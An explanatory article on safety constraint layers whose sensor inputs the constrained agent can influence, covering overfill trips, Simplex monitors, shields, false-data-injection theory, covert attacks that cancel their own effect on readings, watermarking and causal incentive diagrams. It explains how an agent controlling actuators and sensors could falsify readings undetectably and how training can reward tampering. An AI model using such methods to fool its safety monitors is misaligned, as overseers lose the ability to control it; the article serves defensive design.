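# Safety constraints whose inputs the constrained agent can influence

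## What a constraint layer is and where its inputs come from

A constraint layer is a mechanism outside an agent that blocks, changes or overrides the agent's actions when a stated condition does not hold. Factories, aircraft, power grids and software systems all have constraint layers, usually because nobody can prove that the agent will always act safely. The layer relies on readings, records and messages, so it protects only as well as these inputs match the facts. It can be less reliable when the agent can influence these inputs, for instance because the agent runs the sensor, writes the record or sends the message.

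A fuel storage tank illustrates the parts of a constraint layer. A control system fills the tank through a valve and tracks the liquid level with a gauge. Because the control system might overfill the tank, the plant adds a high-level trip: a second level sensor, logic that compares its reading with a fixed limit, and a second valve that stops the inflow when the reading reaches it. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* uses this arrangement as its simple example of a safety function, and PI Process Instrumentation's *A systemic approach to storage tank overfill protection* divides an overfill trip into the same three parts.

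The agent is whatever chooses how much to pump. At a depot, it is an automatic controller or a control-room operator. Elsewhere, it may be a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions that a computer has fitted to experience) or a language model with access to tools. The trip is the constraint layer. Its input channel is the whole path from the liquid's height to the number that the logic compares with the limit. An input is independent if neither the agent nor the failure the layer guards against can change it.

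### From the liquid to the valve

In one common design, a float rides on the liquid and a transmitter turns its height into an electric current, by convention 4 milliamperes for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. A wire carries the current to the logic, which converts it back into metres. If the tank is 10 metres tall and the trip acts at 9, the logic shuts the valve when the current reaches 18.4 milliamperes.

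The float can jam, leaving the current at an ordinary value while the liquid rises above the float. A cut wire is easier to detect because the current drops to zero, a value that no liquid level produces. The system can then take the safe action by default, as Control Engineering advises. The conversion back into metres is a less obvious weak point. If the company replaces the tank with one 8 metres tall and nobody changes the settings, liquid at the brim produces 16.8 milliamperes, the logic correctly reads 8 metres, and the valve stays open while the tank overflows.

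Control Engineering describes a case of this sort, in which reducing a tank's capacity can defeat the control system's transmitter and the trip's transmitter together, even if the two use different sensing technologies and different people calibrated them. The instruments are separate, but both depend on the same wrong fact about the tank. Engineers call an event that disables several supposedly separate protections at once a common-cause failure, and preventing it is a main purpose of the standards that keep safety systems apart from control. The valve at the far end can also stick, but that is a failure of the layer's action, since the input channel ends at the logic, which has already produced the correct output by then.

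Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had both a gauge and a separate high-level switch, and on the night of 10 December 2005 both failed. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators who investigated, the gauge stopped registering the rising level at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge's three alarms, set at successive heights, all depended on that frozen reading, so none could sound. The independent switch, set higher up, should have closed the valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the installers apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. After a routine test, the switch no longer worked. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 06:00. A high-level switch gives no signal in normal operation, so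 a fault like this can go unnoticed until the tank is full.

### Four ways for an agent to affect an input

Nobody at Buncefield tried to falsify the trip's input. An agent that wanted a different reading, or merely benefited from one, could produce it in several ways.

The agent can change the signal anywhere between the sensor and the logic. Many ride-on mowers have a switch under the seat that stops the engine when the rider gets off. An owner who rewires the switch so that the circuit always registers a rider can climb down and leave the blades turning. On the tank, a device that holds the current at 12 milliamperes would falsify the signal in the same way.

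The agent can also change the conditions at the sensor without tampering with the instrument. An office worker who puts a cold pack on a working thermostat gets more heat. A suspected case came to light in Paris in April 2026, where users of the betting website Polymarket were wagering on the city's daily temperature. NPR (2026) reported that one trader staked $119 on a reading above the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit and made $21,398 when the recorded temperature jumped. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and inspected the station, and the service then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. As of late April, nobody had publicly established what happened to the sensor. If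 someone did warm it, a cryptographic signature on the signal would not have helped, because the false reading would still have been correctly signed.

Some constraint layers have no sensor for a fact they need, so they rely on what the agent reports. A website that sells alcohol asks visitors whether they are over 18 and admits anyone who clicks yes. Buncefield's gauge also had such an input. Operators could enter a tank's intended movement, and the system could raise an alarm if the level moved differently. The European Union's Joint Research Centre notes in a paper on the accident that the settings for tank 912 were apparently wrong that night and that operators had not been using the function properly. A software agent often supplies the fact as an argument in a request, such as a field stating that a database holds only test data.

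Finally, an agent can change the records and settings that give a measurement its meaning. A child whose tablet locks after two hours a day may be able to get a new allowance by setting the clock past midnight, even though the tablet counted every minute accurately. The trip with the wrong tank height in its settings fails the same way. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of AI agents that manage local power grids, distinguishes corrupted channels, such as false telemetry from solar installations, from corrupted records, such as a label that assigns an installation to the wrong one of the grid's three phases. Xia defines the provenance of a piece of evidence as the set of channels and records it depends on. When an agent and the gate that checks it use evidence with the same provenance, one corruption can mislead both. If the gate then approves an action that actually breaks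 the limits, Xia calls the result a shared-evidence failure.

### Faults, attackers and agents that gain

The same false number can have quite different causes, and a good defence against one of them may be useless against another.

Random faults, such as jammed floats and corroded wires, occur whether or not the tank is nearly full, so duplicating the sensor works well against them. If each of two sensors fails on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in ten thousand. Routine testing shortens the time a dead sensor goes unnoticed.

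An outside attacker chooses when to falsify a reading and what value to give it. The figure of one in ten thousand then means very little, because someone who can falsify one sensor over a network can often falsify its duplicate the same way, and a false reading inside the normal range passes a simple plausibility check. Useful defences keep the attacker out, with authenticated messages and locked cabinets, or add a data source that the attacker cannot reach.

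Locks and passwords give much less protection against an agent that has legitimate access to part of the input channel, such as the operator who enters tank movements or the controller that runs the pump. A false low reading may help either one do better by its own standard, because it spares the operator an interruption and lets the controller pump more. The agent need not intend to falsify the reading. Suppose engineers train a policy to pump as many litres as possible without setting off the trip. Training can reinforce any behaviour that keeps the reading low, such as pumping in bursts during which a sticky float lags behind the liquid, even if nothing in the policy represents the float. The remedy is to put the input out of the agent's reach or to remove what the agent gains from a false one. Causal models can be used to state precisely when such a gain exists.

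These causes are harder to tell apart in operation than on paper. Xia observes that malicious and accidental changes to a grid parameter look the same in the evidence, so a gate has to handle both. Knowing which causes are likely mainly helps the designer decide whether to spend money on a duplicate sensor, a lock or a meter that the agent cannot influence.

### The main forms of constraint layer

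The industrial trip is the crudest form of constraint layer because it only compares a measurement with a limit. Other forms also examine the action the agent proposes to take next.

In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system while a monitor checks that the situation is still recoverable. If recovery is at risk, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Engineers who have proved a slow sorting program correct can still use a fast one they cannot prove correct, provided that the fast program can only rearrange the items, a checker confirms the result is in order, and the slow program does the job whenever the fast one is late or wrong. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal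 flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle. Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. That condition protects the backup's software, but a system could meet it even if the monitor reads a sensor that the complex component can affect.

The monitor has to check whether the backup could still rescue the system. *Certified Control* (2021), on self-driving cars, distinguishes a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, from a smaller recovery region, from which the backup can always keep the car safe. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed is in the safe region but outside the recovery region, because no brakes could stop it in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works out the boundary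 of the recovery region for a vehicle whose strongest braking is one unit of deceleration. At distance *d* from the wall and closing speed *v*, the vehicle can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. The monitor calculates where the proposed action would take the vehicle next, allows the action if the condition would still hold there, and otherwise substitutes full braking. Both *d* and *v* are measurements. With 8 metres left and braking of one metre per second squared, the true speed limit is 4 metres per second. If a sensor wrongly reads 18 metres, the monitor allows up to 6 metres per second, and at that speed the vehicle needs 18 metres to stop but has only 8.

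F-16 fighter aircraft carry a layer of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues also identify the hazard that, if the navigation unit fails, a false input could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The design therefore withholds the automatic manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem has failed. Other systems include a failure monitor, which looks for dead or stale sensor signals. Such checks are better at catching random faults than false readings that are fresh and plausible. Engineers now propose the Simplex arrangement for controllers that contain neural networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with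 Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller proposes actions, and its authority to carry them out depends on the runtime monitor.

A shield does a similar job for an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule (for instance, that the water in a tank never drops below one litre) and a coarse model of how the surroundings respond to actions. The shield can sit before the agent and offer it a list of safe actions at each step, or after the agent and correct an action only when it would break the rule. The model lets the shield act early enough to prevent a violation. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

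"Safety filter" is the broader term for any automatic process that monitors an agent's decisions and modifies an action when necessary to prevent a violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns an action. The filter intervenes if and only if the proposed action would immediately take the system out of the largest set of safe states within which some controller could keep it.

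That definition takes the current state as given. Xia remarks that Simplex architectures and shields both assume a monitor that observes the true state, and their guarantees usually depend on this assumption. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call such a shield a perfect-perception shield and give a method for relaxing the assumption. They use labelled data to estimate how often a perception system, such as a camera with a neural network, mistakes one state for another, and they put an interval around each error rate. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over states that fits the observations so far. It allows an action only if, under every one of these distributions, the perfect-perception shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds when the true error rates lie within the intervals. An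 agent that can dazzle the camera changes those rates, and the data engineers collected beforehand don't limit how much the rates can change.

A permission check is the constraint layer for software agents. When a language model asks to delete a file or transfer money, the check allows or denies the request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains that structured requests are comparatively easy to police because each names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can authenticate the caller, check the form of the arguments and keep a record. But an argument in the right form can still be false, so Zhu and Cai want verification to compare the observed state of the world with the task and its constraints, rather than rely on the model's report of success.

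### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but it cannot show that a particular sensor meets them. Reliability analysis combines failure rates from tests and service records to estimate the failure rate of a whole layer. Analysts can use it to compare designs before anyone builds them, but the estimate is wrong when they overlook a shared cause of failure.

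Accident investigators work backward from one disaster to its causes. The Buncefield team spent over four years tracing the causes as far back as the missing padlock. Such an inquiry shows that a path to failure exists, but not how common it is. Investigations of attacks also miss any attack that nobody notices. Surveys of workers can cover conduct that never led to an accident, to the extent that people admit to it.

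Experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause because the experimenter knows the true state and can change one input at a time. In Xia's simulated grid, the true state is hidden from both the agent and the gate but known to the experimenter, who can therefore count every unsafe approval. The simulated requests are deliberately close to the voltage limit, so the error rates do not carry over to an ordinary day on a real grid. Observations of AI agents in use involve real permissions and consequences, and much of this evidence comes from the companies that build the agents. Zhu and Cai accept such first-party material as evidence that a system exists and of the failures its maker discloses. They list incomplete counts of the cases in which failures could have occurred and a lack of independent replication among its typical limitations.

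## What control theory says about enforcing a limit on falsified measurements

Many constraint layers estimate the quantity they limit instead of measuring it directly. A power company, for example, combines hundreds of imperfect readings into a state estimate, the best reconstruction of the grid's condition from those readings. Engineers have long had methods for finding broken meters. Since the late 2000s, control theorists have studied what happens when someone deliberately chooses the false readings. For simple enough systems, they can state exactly how many false sensors an estimate can withstand.

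### False data that fit the model

The standard model is *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* lists the *n* unknown quantities that describe the system's state, *z* lists the *m* meter readings, and *e* is measurement noise. The matrix *H* has one row per meter and converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. In a power grid, *x* consists mostly of voltage angles, and engineers build *H* from the network's layout and line impedances.

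The weighted least squares estimate *x̂* minimizes the sum of squared differences between *z* and *Hx̂*, with more weight on the more precise meters. It equals (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, where the diagonal matrix *W* holds one divided by each meter's noise variance. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the part of the data that the estimate leaves unexplained. A residual test raises an alarm when the length of the residual exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the squared length, in units of each meter's noise standard deviation, follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so operators can set the threshold to give the false alarm rate they will accept.

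A tank has three level sensors and a limit of 8.5 metres. The state is a single number, the level, and *H* is a column of three ones, so if the sensors are equally good, the least-squares estimate is the average of their readings. If the true level is 9.0 metres and one sensor reports 8.0, the average is 8.67 and the median, which a single bad sensor cannot move far, is 9.0. Both are above the limit, so the trip closes the valve. If two sensors report 8.0, the average falls to 8.33 and the median to 8.0. Both are then below the limit, so the valve stays open and the tank keeps filling.

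A trip that uses only the median gives no sign of trouble. The residual is 0.82 metres long whether one sensor is false or two, so a residual test would raise an alarm in both cases but could not tell them apart. With sensor noise of 0.05 metres, the squared residual in units of the noise is about 267, well above the threshold of 9.2 that limits false alarms to one in a hundred. Early grid engineers would then discard the reading furthest from the estimate, which removes the false reading if one sensor is false but the only true reading if two are.

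If all three sensors report 8.0, the residual is zero and the alarm stays silent. The same thing can happen in any system that fits the linear model. Suppose an attacker adds a vector *a* to the readings and chooses *a* = *Hc*, which is exactly the change that a real shift of the state by *c* would cause. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

and the new residual is

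*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The attacker can shift the estimate by any amount *c* without changing the residual. In the tank example, *c* is minus one metre.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this result, which they had first presented in 2009. They also proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such a vector. On the tank, that means controlling all three sensors. A grid can be much more vulnerable, because each meter depends on only a few state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only ten meters to put a chosen error into one chosen variable.

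This would be hard for an outsider. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance, and alter meters that are often inside guarded substations. Their linear model is also only an approximation for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. But software that plans the grid's operation may have the current layout as part of its job, and would then only need to alter the meters. The false data also don't have to fit perfectly, since the threshold allows for ordinary noise. Xia shows that telemetry from solar installations can steer a local grid's estimate with little change in the residual, because there are few other measurements to check it against.

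*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) defines an attack as undetectable if the system could produce the same outputs in some normal operating condition. For example, three sensors that read 8.0 metres on a tank filled to 9.0 give the same data as three accurate sensors on a tank filled to 8.0, so a better statistical test would not help.

### How many false sensors an estimate can survive

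The tank tolerates one falsified sensor out of three. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) derives the corresponding limit for any linear system whose state changes over time. An estimator can recover the state despite *s* falsified sensors if and only if the state remains observable, meaning the remaining sensors still determine it, after any 2*s* sensors are removed. Equivalently, any two different states must eventually produce different readings on more than 2*s* sensors.

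To prove this, suppose two states give different readings on only 2*s* sensors, and split those sensors into two groups, A and B, of *s* each. Let group A report what it would read in the first state and group B what it would read in the second. All other sensors read the same in both states. The data then fit both the first state with group B falsified and the second state with group A falsified, and no calculation can determine which is true. The simplest case is a tank with two sensors, one reading 9 metres and the other 8.

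It follows that an estimator can never correct for false readings from half the sensors or more. With *p* sensors, the most it can correct for is *p*/2 − 1 rounded up, which gives one for three sensors and two for five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense, reach this maximum, but ordinary machines can be among the exceptions. For example, suppose a car has one satellite receiver and ten wheel-speed sensors. Only the receiver's readings depend on where the car started, so eleven sensors are not enough to correct for a false receiver. If the receiver has been wrong by the same distance from the start, the estimator cannot even detect the error.

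Detection is generally easier than correction. According to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), which analyzes one reading of the whole grid at a time, an attack on some meters can be impossible to identify only if an undetectable attack exists on some set of at most twice as many meters. A system with three sensors on a tank can therefore detect an attack on two of them but correct an attack on only one. A constraint layer can use this difference by taking the safe action whenever its sensors disagree, but then anyone who can falsify one sensor can stop the plant.

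Fawzi and colleagues assume that the defender knows the system's equations exactly and that the honest sensors have no noise. They also assume that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed, because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. They put no limit on the size or pattern of the false values, so the theorem is more useful against attackers than older work on noisy sensors, which assumed that errors stay small or follow a known distribution.

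Applying the theorem to a large system can be slow. Finding out how many false sensors a system tolerates may require checking every subset of its sensors, and the best estimator has to search for the smallest set of falsified sensors that would explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that may correct fewer false sensors. They also show that no controller can stabilise the system from its outputs despite the attacks unless some method can also recover the state.

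### An agent that controls both the pump and the gauge

So far the attacker has only changed readings. Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, considered an attacker who can also change the commands on their way to the plant. The plant is linear. If the controller sends the command *u*, the output is *Pu* + *d*, where *P* is the plant's response to commands and *d* collects disturbances and sensor noise. The attacker adds an extra command *v*, and the true output becomes *P*(*u* + *v*) + *d*. The attacker then uses a model of the plant to compute *Pv* and subtracts it from the reading. The controller receives

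*P*(*u* + *v*) + *d* − *Pv* = *Pu* + *d*,

which is exactly what it would have received with no attack. Noise and disturbances come through unaltered, so the reading has all the usual irregularities. The attacker does not have to know anything about the controller, because the cancellation works for any *u*.

Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals whose sluice gates a controller operates over a network. From the 50th minute, the attacker held the water in the first canal 0.1 metres below the controller's target. When the controller raised its target from 0.64 to 0.94 metres, its readings rose to 0.94 but the water rose only to 0.84. The largest sign of the attack in the readings was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 metres in the second canal's reported level. Smith judged that noise and small changes in flow would hide it.

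Smith argues that the attacker's model can be wrong by as much as the engineers designed the controller to tolerate, though he leaves the exact size of that margin to later work. Linearity matters more, because in a nonlinear plant the attacker has to know what else the plant is doing to work out the effect of the extra command. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) extends the attack to a nonlinear output of a vehicle, but the attacker first has to eavesdrop on commands and readings to estimate the vehicle's state.

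Smith's attack is the hardest case for a constraint layer because the agent already has most of what the attack requires. An outsider has to break into the actuators and sensors and obtain a model of the plant. The agent already operates the actuators, and if it has run the plant for months or learned its policy in a simulator, it probably has a good model. Once it can also alter the readings, an overfilled tank looks the same as a normal one on the channels it controls.

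A constraint layer can detect falsified measurements better if it also measures the actuation. If it has its own flow meter at the inlet, the meter registers the extra inflow, which is inconsistent with the reported level. The agent may still be able to attribute the missing water to unusually high customer demand, so the layer would have to measure the outflow as well.

### What a margin for error buys

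Engineers who cannot rule out false readings can keep the system far enough from the edge of the safe region to tolerate them. Working out how far is easier with a rule that limits the next action near the edge, and a control barrier function is a common way to write one. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It is a barrier function if, at every safe state, some action *u* keeps the rate of change of *h* at or above −α(*h*(*x*)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The rule lets the safety margin *h* shrink, but more slowly as the state nears the edge, and not at all once it is there.

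For the tank, the margin *h* is 8.5 metres minus the level. If α multiplies the margin by 2 per hour, the level may rise by at most 2 × (8.5 − level) metres per hour. It may rise by up to 1 metre per hour at 8.0 metres, 0.2 at 8.4 and zero at 8.5. A safety filter built on this rule replaces a forbidden action with the nearest one the rule allows. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes, such a filter evaluates its safety function at the current state, which in practice means the state the sensors report.

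Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted the rule to imperfect measurements, assuming that the estimated state is never more than ε from the true state. Their version applies the rule at the estimated state and adds a margin proportional to ε and to how sharply the terms of the rule change from one state to the next. The margin can be larger for stronger actions, because an error about the state can also be an error about what the action will do. They prove that a controller that obeys this stricter rule keeps the true state safe as long as the error stays within ε.

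The stricter rule allows the tank's level to rise by 2 × (8.5 − reading − ε) metres per hour. With ε at 0.2 metres, filling stops when the reading reaches 8.3. The true level is then 8.5, the tank's limit, if the sensor reads 0.2 too low, but only 8.1 if it reads 0.2 too high. An error bound of 0.2 metres can therefore leave 0.4 metres of usable tank empty.

The same doubling appears in the general theory. Dean and colleagues calculate how large the error can be at each true state before a safe action might no longer exist. This limit is half the limit for a known estimate. The tolerable error is smallest where the controls have little effect on the safety margin and the system's own motion barely meets the safety condition.

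A simulation tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, a standard barrier filter let the machine leave its safe region, while the robust filter kept it inside. The robust filter also worked when the simulated machine estimated its position and pitch from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly over the assumed bound of 0.2, but the machine stayed safe because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, which leaves some margin. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) repeated the demonstration on a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

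A deliberate falsification can exceed the error bound. Suppose the tank's sensor reads a metre too low and the rule still assumes an error of at most 0.2 metres. At a true level of 9.0 metres, the reading is 8.0 and the rule allows the level to rise at 0.6 metres per hour. Filling stops at a reading of 8.3, when the true level is 9.3. The rule raises no error, but it enforces a limit that is too high by the amount of the falsification minus ε.

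The designer could set ε to one metre, but then filling would stop at a reading of 7.5 metres even when the sensor is perfectly accurate, and an agent that can shift the reading by two metres would still get past the limit. Dean and colleagues derive ε for a camera from the number of training images near each state, but this ε bounds the errors only while nobody interferes with the camera.

### Filters that count false sensors

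Recent work assumes a limit on how many sensors are falsified, but not on how large the falsification is. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the defence, but can alter at most *s* of the *p* sensors. The filter goes through every group of *p* − *s* sensors, since at least one such group must be unaltered. For each group, it estimates the state and checks whether the group's recent readings fit that estimate and the equations of motion. It treats every estimate that passes as a plausible state, then picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the barrier rule in all of them.

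This filter does better than the median on the tank with two false sensors. Each sensor alone gives a plausible level, so the filter stops the inflow as soon as any one of them reaches 8.5 metres.

There may be no action that is safe for every plausible state. Suppose the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. If the accurate sensor shows a full tank and the two false ones show a nearly empty tank, filling is unsafe in one plausible state and necessary in the other. Tan and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the state is observable after any *s* sensors are removed and the filter can always find a suitable action. If the state is still observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed, as Fawzi and colleagues require for exact recovery, only one plausible state remains and the barrier rule guarantees that a suitable action exists. When each group of sensors only locates the state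 to within a distance δ, this stronger condition still confines the plausible starting states to within 4δ of the true one.

The simulated vehicle had five sensors, which measured its two position coordinates, heading, and distance and bearing from a fixed point. The attacker falsified both position coordinates to match an invented journey with a slightly different initial heading. When a remote controller relied on these two readings, the vehicle appeared to follow its planned path but actually left the permitted band. The secure filter kept the vehicle inside the band. Any three of the five sensors are enough to locate this vehicle in most kinds of motion, but one alone is not, so safety was guaranteed only if the filter kept finding an action, which it did in the simulation.

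The group had already flown an earlier version on a quadrotor, using a simplified linear model of its horizontal motion. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) sets out the framework for flight control under sensor attacks. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses attacks on neural-network perception, and its filter calculates which states the system could reach given uncertainty about its current state. All of these methods need some limit on what the attacker can do. Tan and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker had to corrupt every sensor to disable a safety filter without raising an alarm.

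### Secret signals and small probes

A passive test only checks the data for anomalies. The defender can also act on the plant and check whether the readings respond, which helps against replay attacks. In these, the attacker records the sensors while the plant is running steadily and plays the recording back during the attack, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University, in an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders replaying security videos. The attacker needs no model of the plant, and the recording passes a residual test because it consists of real readings from steady operation.

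A watermark is a small random signal that the defender adds to the actuation and keeps secret. On the tank, the constraint layer could vary the pump speed slightly from second to second. In live readings, the level would rise a little faster after each increase. In a recording, the variations would match an earlier random signal unrelated to the current one. To tell the two apart, the layer multiplies each unexplained change in the reading by the variation that should have caused it, and averages the products. The average settles at a positive number for live readings and near zero for a replay.

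The test takes time because noise hides a weak watermark. If the watermark's effect on each reading is a tenth of the noise, the layer needs about 900 readings before the average for live data is three standard deviations above zero. At one reading a second, that is 15 minutes, long enough to overfill some tanks. A stronger watermark shortens the test but disturbs the process more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and shows how to approach the best watermark even when the defender does not initially know the system's parameters.

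Watermarks can also expose readings that an attacker computes from a model. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) considers a malicious sensor and an honest actuator. The sensor's owner may know every command, and can then simulate a plant that responds correctly. If the actuator adds a watermark to each command, the owner sees only the combined effect of the watermark and the natural disturbances and cannot separate them. This defense works only if the agent cannot see the final command. An agent that reads the pump's actual speed can include the correct response to the watermark in its false readings.

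Smith's attacker can get past a watermark without knowing the secret signal it uses. The real plant responds to the signal, and the real sensor records that response. The attacker subtracts only the effect of the extra command, so the response to the secret signal stays in the measurement. Smith states that probing signals will not reveal the attack. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* proves more broadly that, for linear systems, injecting monitoring signals does not help a monitor that already makes full use of the system's dynamics.

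This seems to contradict *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues), which recommends active detection because passive detection can fail against attackers who know the model and control some of the channels. The disagreement is mostly about what the attacker knows. If false data already fit a linear system perfectly, a known probe adds the same response to the true and false explanations, so both still fit the data equally well. A secret probe helps when the attacker has to produce the response without knowing the probe.

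A defender can also prevent an attacker from correctly subtracting its own effect from the readings. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) reviews a scheme in which a device at the sensor transforms each reading before it enters the network, and the receiver reverses the transformation. Suppose the secret transformation multiplies readings by 1.3. An attacker who has raised the level in a tank by 0.5 metres subtracts 0.5 from the transmitted number, but this lowers the decoded reading by only 0.38 metres, leaving 0.12 metres visible. A fixed factor would be easy to learn, so practical schemes have to be less predictable. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) develops a time-varying code and reports a test of it on a simulated flight control system. Like a cryptographic signature, a code gives no protection against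 an agent that physically warms the thermometer.

A layer could also test a small part of a proposed action before approving the rest. For a large pumping job, it could allow a tenth of the pumping and check that the level rises by a tenth of the predicted amount. Xia's grid gate includes such a step, comparing the response at meters the attacker cannot influence. If the agent can change the reading and knows the probe is under way, it can report the expected rise.

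### Which channels the agent controls

All of these theorems start from an assumption about the attacker's access. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, which signals the attacker can read, and which ones the attacker can change. An engineer who has placed an agent in this scheme can often get a definite answer from the theory, but the theory includes no method for placing the agent.

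The number *s* depends on the agent's access to cabinets, passwords and settings, and it can be larger than it looks. An agent that can edit a tank-height setting shared by three level transmitters controls all three, even if they come from different makers. The number can also change when a technician gives the agent a maintenance login.

An agent that completely controls a set of sensors can make them produce the same data as untampered sensors, so even years without a residual alarm don't rule out falsified readings. Someone has to trace each channel from the physical quantity to the logic that enforces the limit and find out who can alter the signal along the way.

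## Causal models of when an agent gains by altering a measurement

An agent that can alter a measurement does not always gain by doing so. A depot's pump controller may be able to change the reading of a thermometer in the car park, but its goals don't depend on that reading. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have found a way to identify the measurements that an agent could gain from altering. They developed it mainly for measurements that determine the reward. Designers don't usually reward an agent for a constraint layer's readings, but the agent can gain from altering those too, because it loses reward when the layer blocks an action.

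### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes with arrows between them. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node at the arrow's tail can affect it. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

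In the causal model of the fuel tank, the decision is what the pump controller does in the next hour, which may include interfering with the trip's level sensor. The chance nodes are the true level, the trip's reading and the valve's position, and the utility is the amount of fuel pumped. The decision affects the level and, if the controller can reach the sensor, the reading. The level also affects the reading, the reading affects the valve, and the valve affects the amount pumped.

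Incentives follow directed paths, in which all the arrows point forwards. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives *A* → *B* → *C* as an example of a directed path and *A* ← *B* → *C* as an example of a path that is not directed. In the second, *B* affects both *A* and *C*, so they may rise and fall together, but changing *A* does not change *C*. For example, cold weather increases sales of both coats and heating oil, but an oil depot cannot increase its sales by giving away coats.

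In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent following an optimal policy has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if letting its decision change *X*, while the decision's other effects stay the same, would change the expected utility. In symbols, E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*] for every optimal policy, where *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would take if the agent chose *d*. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility. The trip's reading lies on such a path, which runs from the decision to the reading, then to the valve and the fuel pumped. The car-park thermometer does not. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a similar example, a variable that doesn't influence reward, to show where no incentive exists.

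An arrow in a diagram means only that one variable can depend on another, so the theorem concerns what the diagram allows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. For example, if customers draw off fuel so quickly that the level never comes near 9 metres, the trip never acts and the controller gains nothing from a false reading, but the diagram is the same as for a nearly full tank. A diagram also contains no quantities, so it cannot show whether a gain outweighs the effort needed to get it.

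The absence of a path is a strong result, but it depends on the designer having drawn every arrow. If the designer forgets that the controller's maintenance login can edit the tank height, the diagram will be falsely reassuring. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowledge of the causal structure, though they add that much of it follows from the designer's own choices. Their definition also leaves out side effects, such as pump vibration that could make a float stick even if nobody gained from it.

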